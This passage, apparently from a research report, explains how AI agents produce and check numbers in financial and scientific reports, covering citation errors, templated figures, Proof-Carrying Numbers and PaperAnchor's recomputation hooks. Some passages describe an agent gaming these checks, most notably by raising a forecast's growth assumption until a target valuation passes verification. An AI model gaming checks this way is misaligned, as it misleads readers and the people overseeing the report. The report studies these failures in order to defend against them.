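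Some of the misattributed numbers were closely related to the claim. One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error, and another credited its new method with the baseline's score. Other numbers had nothing to do with the claim. For example, a running time of 1.57 seconds became a multiplier of 1.57 for the number of operations in a quantum circuit.

A program that accepted any number in the files would have accepted 95% of the unsupported numbers in the first sample and 87% in the second. These figures include the few numbers that annotators couldn't trace to any source. The program would also have accepted 88% of the values that the team had deliberately changed, because the files contained so many numbers that most values matched something by chance. Annual reports also contain thousands of numbers, so a search for "200" could easily match a number unrelated to revenue.

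Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that compares the words around a claim with the labels in the result files. It also tests whether slightly different values would fit those labels equally well. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 (92%) came from the right result. But it certified only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the rest were also traceable, so treating an uncertified number as false would usually be a mistake.

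Given the same evidence as the human annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones. The stricter checker accepted seven of the unsupported ones. The two work well together, since 51 of the 52 claims they both accepted in a subset of 129 were traceable.

These results come from one set of science tasks, and both annotators belonged to the research team, so the four-in-five figure may not apply to financial reports. However, a study of 5,000 annual reports found a broadly similar pattern. Lugo reports in *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* that when AI had the filing, it invented figures less than 2% of the time. More often, it picked the wrong figure, confused two line items or misread the scale. The overall error rate was 18.24% with plain text, 15.75% with web pages and 9.19% with XBRL, which nearly eliminated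 scale errors because it gives amounts in full dollars.

A citation to an exact table cell can be wrong even when the calculation's result is right. In *Same-Number Citation Swaps*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) examined 192 calculations by GPT-4.1-mini. Of the 170 with the right result, 27 cited cells that didn't support the calculation. Xu and colleagues then changed citations to point to a different cell containing the same number. One calculation divided Intel's 2010 share-return index of 157 by a technology index of 191. The technology index was also 191 in 2011, so moving the citation to the 2011 column left the answer at 0.82. That answer is still correct for 2010, but an agent that later updated the calculation from that citation could use the wrong year.

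Jev, a model that estimates whether evidence supports a claim, accepted four of six citations that Xu and colleagues had moved to a table cell with the wrong meaning, and rejected two of six that they had moved to a valid alternative. When the column heading was added to the citation, Jev rejected all four wrong citations it had accepted, but two valid ones fell just below the acceptance threshold. In a follow-up on new pages, Jev accepted two of 15 wrong citations and rejected five of the 15 correct ones they had replaced. The samples are small and mostly artificial, so they show that both errors happen but not how common they are in real reports.

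### What internal and external checks establish

An internal check compares the report's figures with each other, and an external check compares them with something outside the report. The table shows the most that passing each kind of check can establish.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate a derived figure from the report | The figures fit together | Any input that the report uses consistently |
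| Search the sources for the number | The number exists somewhere | What the number refers to |
| Compare the number and its binding with an authoritative source | The source gives that value for that quantity | The source itself, and anything calculated from the number |
| Compare the formula with an accepted definition | The calculation measures what its name says | The values put into the formula |

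A report can pass external checks and still contradict itself, for example if it correctly copies conflicting estimates of the same market from two sources. Only comparing the figures within the report would show the conflict.

External checks also depend on which documents are used. Luo and colleagues note that their labels for investment memos show whether a claim matches selected company disclosures, not whether it is true. If a company misstates its revenue in those disclosures, a report that copies the number will pass the check.

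The inference at the start of this section needs stronger premises to be valid. A derived figure is correct if its inputs have the right values and are matched to the right quantities, its formula suits the quantity being calculated, and its arithmetic is right. Recalculation tests the arithmetic, but the inputs and formula need external checks.

A long table may depend on only a few outside facts, which can greatly reduce how much a reader has to check against sources. The invented forecast table has 24 cells, but only three are past results that the agent had to find: equipment revenue, services revenue and EBITDA for 2025. Comparing those three with the company's accounts would have exposed the competitor's $200 million. The other 21 cells are totals or forecasts. A reader can recalculate the totals, but no filing can confirm that revenue will grow 9.2% a year until 2030. The reader can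 only judge whether that assumption is reasonable, for example by comparing it with the company's past growth.

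## Preventing contradictions while the report is written

Contradictions arise when an agent produces or edits each copy of a figure separately. The alternative is to store each figure once and have software fill in every mention from the stored value.

### Building the invented report from stored figures

The invented report needs only four stored figures. Its growth rate, 2030 margin and valuation multiple are assumptions, and its 2025 revenue comes from the company's accounts. Each has a name, and formulas calculate every other figure. The table shows the effect of lowering the growth assumption from 12% to 9%.

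| Name | Where the value comes from | At 12% | At 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| growth | Typed once | 12% | 9% |
| margin_2030 | Typed once | 25% | 25% |
| multiple | Typed once | 10 | 10 |
| revenue_2025 | Company accounts | $200 million | $200 million |
| revenue_2030 | revenue_2025 × (1 + growth)^5 | $352 million | $308 million |
| ebitda_2030 | revenue_2030 × margin_2030 | $88 million | $77 million |
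| value_2030 | ebitda_2030 × multiple | $881 million | $769 million |

The prose uses the same names, so the agent writes the summary as "Revenue grows {growth} a year, to {revenue_2030} in 2030", and software fills in the values whenever it builds the document. After the change to 9%, the next build updates the assumptions, forecast table, valuation, summary and charts together. The software should calculate with unrounded values and round only what it prints, which is why ten times a figure printed as $88 million appears as $881 million.

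The forecast table also splits revenue into equipment and services. Stored growth rates for both divisions and for total revenue could conflict, because any two determine the third, so one has to be calculated from the other two. Suppose the analyst stores 7% growth for equipment and calculates services revenue as the remainder. If total revenue grows 12% a year, services revenue has to grow 23% a year, from $50 million to $142 million. With 9% total growth, it has to grow 14% a year, to $97 million. Printing the implied services growth rate would show readers how demanding the 12% assumption is.

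When a figure changes, the words that describe it are harder to update than the number itself. If a growth rate changes from 12% to 9%, for example, "double-digit growth" becomes false. Software can choose some words by rule, such as printing "buy" only if the estimated value is at least 10% above the price. For the rest, it can list the sentences that use a changed figure for the agent or analyst to reread.

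### A shared financial model

Many analysts already store figures this way in a spreadsheet, where one cell holds the growth assumption and hundreds of formulas refer to it. An agent could build the spreadsheet first and take every number in the report from it.

Agents still find that first step hard. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 agents on 101 tasks that required building a financial spreadsheet from scratch. Two of its 129 grading criteria apply the principle directly, requiring that formulas contain no typed numbers and that one labelled date drive the whole timeline. The best agent passed 16% of the tasks. The standard is strict, since a pass requires every answer to be right and very few violations of the other criteria, some of which concern formatting. But the agents' numerical accuracy was also below 60% on tasks of medium difficulty or harder.

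One task asks for daily, monthly and yearly figures that always agree. A cost of $100 a day comes to $3,100 in January and $2,800 in February. Poeltl and colleagues warn that an agent might divide the yearly $36,500 by twelve and get $3,041.67 for every month, which contradicts the daily figures. The same task contains a circular calculation, because the discount rate depends on the value of the company's equity, which depends on the discount rate. If an agent guesses that the equity is worth $60 million, calculates $80 million and stops, it has used two values for the same equity. To avoid this, it has to repeat the calculation until the two values agree.

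Two earlier tests showed similar weaknesses. In *MBABench* (2026), agents' performance fell sharply once tasks needed more than a few chained calculations. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), human experts averaged 77.2% on financial modelling tasks, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 and 61.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models' work was often too inconsistent for professional use.

When a report's figures all come from one shared spreadsheet, a wrong formula puts the same error on every page that uses its result. Numbers in the prose can still differ from the spreadsheet unless software inserts them there too.

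### Text that takes its numbers from code

Programs such as knitr and Quarto can insert numbers into a report automatically. The writer puts a short piece of code in the sentence where the number belongs, and the program runs the code each time it builds the document. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) points out that a number produced this way can't go out of date.

A language model can write the name of a data field in place of a value, as in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), and a parser substitutes the value afterwards. The model can also write a simple calculation, such as the sum of two fields. But it can still write text without references, so it could type a number from memory. A stricter system would reject any digits that the model types itself.

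Tables and charts can draw on the same data as the prose. *Automatic Slide Updating with User-Defined Dynamic Templates and Natural Language Instructions* (2026) describes slides whose table, chart and summary all come from one set of computed results. Values in an existing report can also be linked to the data. In *AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents* (2026), an agent takes a paragraph with a marked value and writes an expression that calculates the value from the data.

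### Proof-Carrying Numbers

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a method that lets the model type its own numbers but controls how they appear to the reader. The method stores each trusted value as a "claim" with an identifier, an indicator, an entity, a time, a value and a unit. The model attaches the claim's identifier to each number it writes. The program that displays the text then compares the number with the stored value and marks it as verified only if they match. A number with no identifier gets no mark. The model can't fake a mark by typing a tick, because the display program ignores it.

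A policy set in advance defines what counts as a match. It can require exact equality, allow rounding, accept another scale such as thousands, or permit a small difference if the sentence includes a word such as "about". Solatorio gives the example of the Philippines' economic growth in 2024, which the World Bank put at 5.7%. "6%" passes if the policy allows rounding to whole numbers and fails if it requires equality.

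Solatorio proves that every verified number matches a stored claim, and that a stricter policy can only remove marks. These guarantees don't cover the sentence around the number. If the model attached the Philippine claim to a sentence about Indonesia, 5.7% would still match. Two conflicting estimates of a market's size, stored as separate claims, would both get the mark. PCN also compares values but doesn't calculate them, so a compound growth rate would need its own stored claim. PCN therefore prevents a contradiction only when both mentions point to the same claim. Its usefulness also depends on how many numbers the model tags, because untagged numbers stay unverified.

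### PaperAnchor's pass rule

Nguyen and Bagci designed PaperAnchor for coding agents that write machine-learning papers from files of experimental results. To justify each number it adds or changes, the agent writes a one-line description of the calculation and a "recipe", a few lines of Python that calculate the unrounded value from those files. A hook, a program that the coding tool runs automatically at set moments, then reruns the recipe.

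Let r be the recipe's result, v the printed value and d its number of decimal places. The number passes only if

|r − v| ≤ ½ × 10^(−d),

which is the same rounding interval that Calculations 1.1 uses for company filings. If the data gives an accuracy of 81.8421%, a printed 81.8% passes because the difference is 0.0421, less than the permitted 0.05. A printed 84.8% fails, and the agent receives the recipe's value.

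Two further conditions make the rule harder to cheat. The recipe must read at least one data file (prose notes don't count), and every file it reads must be unchanged since the session began, so the agent can't create a file and then cite it. The recipe also may not contain the printed value as a constant or call a rounding function, and a number without a recipe fails.

### Reviewers quote wrong numbers but hardly change their scores

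Agents often revise a paper in a loop, keeping changes that raise the score from an AI reviewer. Nguyen and Bagci tested whether that score would reveal a wrong number. They changed numbers in the prose of 60 machine-learning papers so that each altered number contradicted the rest of its paper. Three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, from smallest to largest) reviewed the original and altered versions.

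When a paper contained five wrong numbers, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of them. Yet the average score fell by only 2.6 points out of 100 for Haiku, 1.6 for Sonnet and 3.3 for Opus. Two reviews of the same unaltered paper differed by 4.8, 3.8 and 2.0 points respectively, so the drop for Haiku and Sonnet was smaller than the normal variation between reviews.

A review that quotes a wrong number in its summary may only be repeating it, so the nine-in-ten figure probably overstates how many reviews recognised an error. The scores were also insensitive to much larger changes. Removing the experiments section and every table lowered them by about six points with Opus and by almost nothing with Haiku. The researchers had required in advance a ten-point drop for this control, and no reviewer's scores fell that far, so they call their planned statistical test inconclusive. In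 a pilot where the judge saw both versions side by side, it preferred the original in 88% to 94% of pairs, but an agent revising a single draft has no correct version to compare it with.

### Errors that agents made themselves

Nguyen and Bagci then had agents revise papers from ten research projects. The 40 finished drafts contained 1,192 numbers the agents had added or changed. Two models independently checked a random sample of 300 against the raw data and agreed that 13, or about 4%, were wrong. People recalculated 122 of the 300, including all those the models had agreed were wrong or disagreed about, and found 16 errors.

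The table compares several automatic checks with the human results. The lookup searched for a stored value that matched each printed number. In the audit, a separate Opus agent recalculated the numbers in the finished draft and gave each a probability of being wrong.

| Check | Errors caught, of 16 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup of stored values | 3 | 8 |
| Recomputation with PaperAnchor | 14 | 27 |
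| Opus audit, sensitive setting | 12 | 10 |
| Opus audit, flagging only probabilities of 50% or more | 9 | 3 |
| Recomputation and sensitive audit together | 16 | 31 |

The lookup did badly because most of the new numbers were calculated values, such as averages, that didn't appear in any file. It flagged many of these even though they were correct, and it often missed wrong numbers because they happened to be close to a stored value.

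Recomputation had a recall of 88% on the numbers people checked, but a precision of about 34%. Those numbers included more flagged ones than a random sample would, so these percentages aren't rates for whole papers. Among the 193 numbers that both models marked correct, recomputation flagged 24, or 12%. Eight of those false alarms came from recipes that calculated the wrong quantity, and seven from recipes that read a prose note. Most of the others came from numbers with a missing or unfinished recipe, which an agent could fix during a live session.

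### When the check should run

Another experiment tested the same recomputation at different points in the writing process. Nguyen and Bagci planted 138 errors in 24 papers, up to six in each. Most of the errors made the paper's own method look better, and the rest changed only the last digit of a number. Sonnet then revised each paper in response to a review.

| How the check ran | Planted errors left per paper | Errors corrected, of 138 | Agent's turns per paper |
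|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 61 | 7.1 |
| Optional tool | 2.96 | 67 | 6.6 |
| Some edits refused at random, with no check | 2.71 | 73 | 16.5 |
| Opus audit after writing | 0.12 | 135 | 14.0 |
| Automatic feedback after each edit | 0 | 137 | 8.7 |
| Gate that blocks failing edits | 0 | 138 | 19.9 |
| Numbers generated from recipes | 0 | 138 | 7.8 |

The random refusals tested whether being blocked makes an agent more careful. They helped only slightly, so the gate's success came from the check itself. The gate worked no better than feedback, and it more than doubled the number of turns because the agent had to retry blocked edits.

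The final audit nearly matched the automatic checks, and its difference from feedback wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. However, the audit needed a second, larger model, whose turns aren't in the table. It also led the writer to change 14 numbers that were correct according to their recipes, 13 of them because of one disputed count in one paper.

As a side effect, the automatic checks led writers to add fewer new numbers. Writers added about 31 per paper with no check, but only 10 to 13 when each number needed a recipe. In a financial report, fewer numbers would mean fewer chances for a contradiction, but perhaps also less analysis.

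An optional tool helps only if the agent uses it and acts on the result. With the tool available, Sonnet left 2.96 errors per paper, Haiku left 0.83 and Opus left none. The most likely explanation is effort, since Haiku took 38 turns per paper, Opus took 34 and Sonnet took seven. Nguyen and Bagci didn't record whether the agents called the tool, and they didn't run Haiku or Opus without it, so those two might have corrected as many errors on their own. Opus also revised only eight papers. With automatic feedback, none of the three left any planted errors.

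Feedback also worked when the instructions discouraged corrections. In one test, Sonnet was told in a note to keep every result for the paper's own method at least as favourable as in the draft. It still corrected all 96 errors that favoured the method and never altered a recipe to justify a wrong number.

An automatic check can fail without anyone noticing. In early versions of PaperAnchor, a hook that timed out did nothing, and another missed edits that the agent made through the command line. Both failures looked the same as a pass, so a user needs a log showing that the check ran.

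### Why a neighbouring quantity passes

Recomputation missed two errors. In both, the recipe calculated a slightly different quantity from the one the sentence described. In one case, the paper reported 14 data series, and the recipe correctly counted 14 entries. Two of those were variants of other series, so the sentence should have said 12. PaperAnchor checks the number against the recipe's result, but it doesn't check whether the recipe calculates what the sentence describes.

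The same could easily happen with margins. Suppose the invented report gives a 2030 operating margin of 21%, with a recipe that divides EBITDA of $65 million by revenue of $310 million. The number would pass. But if depreciation and amortisation total $15 million, operating profit is only $50 million and the operating margin is 16%. If another section printed 16% with a correct recipe, both numbers would pass and the report would still contradict itself.

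The recipe's one-line description is the best defence. A person or a second model can check it and catch an operating margin described as "EBITDA divided by revenue". Software could also require a full binding for each stored figure and refuse a second entry with the same binding. This would catch two different values labelled as the company's 2030 operating margin. It would still miss a wrong label that matched no other entry, such as an EBITDA margin stored as the company's only operating margin for that year.

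### From research papers to financial reports

PaperAnchor's result about timing probably carries over to financial figures, because an agent edits a sentence about revenue much as it edits one about accuracy. The evidence is narrow, though, because the placement experiments covered only eight research projects, three models from one company and one coding tool, and every planted error was in a number that already had a working recipe.

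Past results carry over fairly well. A recipe can read a company's revenue from a tagged filing just as it reads an experiment's score from a data file. It can still choose the wrong company or year, which was the most common kind of failure in NumTrace.

Forecasts need a different rule, because no data file contains the company's revenue for 2030. The natural solution is an assumptions file that lists each growth rate, margin and multiple once, with the reason for choosing it. Recipes for forecast figures would read their inputs from that file. Passing the check would then mean that $352 million follows from 12% growth, but not that 12% is reasonable.

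The file also creates a new way to cheat. An agent writing a machine-learning paper can't change the experimental results, but one that has to justify a target price could raise the growth assumption until the valuation reaches it, and every number would still pass the check. PaperAnchor's ban on files that change during a session would prevent this, but it would also block a legitimate change from 12% to 9%. A sensible compromise is to let only a person approve changes to the assumptions, and then restart the check from the new file.

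After such a change, feedback would list every typed figure that no longer follows from 9%, and the agent would have to correct each one. If the numbers were generated instead, the next build would replace them all. Generation therefore suits forecast tables and valuations, where one assumption affects many figures.

A financial version of PaperAnchor would also need to check whole numbers below ten, because a multiple such as "eight times EBITDA" matters as much as any other figure in a valuation. PaperAnchor skips these numbers unless they are percentages, since most are counts or section numbers.

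### What finance agents do in 2026

Several finance agents now calculate in code, and some keep the results for later steps. *FinAcumen* (2026) runs its calculations in a session that stores variables, so the model doesn't have to re-enter every quantity for each calculation and risk using different values. *Vibe-Trading* (2026) comes closer to storing each figure once. It saves results under identifiers and checks reported numbers against a set of results it has accepted as evidence.

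FinNextAssist, by Li and colleagues, calls separate programs to calculate financial ratios and returns and to convert currencies. Before finishing, it runs checks, such as whether components add up to their totals, and sends failures back for at most two rounds of revision. It then labels anything still unresolved as unsupported. On the FinDeepResearch tests, it scored 48.5 out of 100 overall, compared with 38.0 for the next best system. On calculation it scored 75.0, about 30 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research.

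Li and colleagues never tested the system without the programs or without the final check, so those scores don't show how much either contributed. When they removed two sub-agents that prepare tables and other evidence but kept the programs, the calculation score fell to 55.0. Replacing the main model, which selects the inputs for the programs, with GPT-4o-mini lowered the full system's score to 67.5.

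FinanceHarness also calculates with tools. Xiao and colleagues report that it raised one model's score on their research questions from 25.3% to 32.4%, and that in tests with a known numerical result, 90.9% of its answers matched that result. Its tools can take some values directly from earlier results, but in the log of a Microsoft valuation, the model entered the five yearly cash flows into the valuation tool as plain numbers. If it mistyped one, the valuation would use a figure that differed from the report's forecast table.

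Neither team counted contradictions in its reports. Judges gave FinanceHarness an average of 4.80 out of 5 for coherence across 11 tasks, but one sample report from that set contradicts itself. Its summary gives a range of values for Alphabet, based on comparison with similar companies, of up to $506.00 a share, or $6.17 trillion for the whole company. The highest result in the calculations is $504.53 a share, or $6.16 trillion, and rounding can't explain the $1.47 gap. Using software to copy the highest calculated result into the summary would have prevented this small error.
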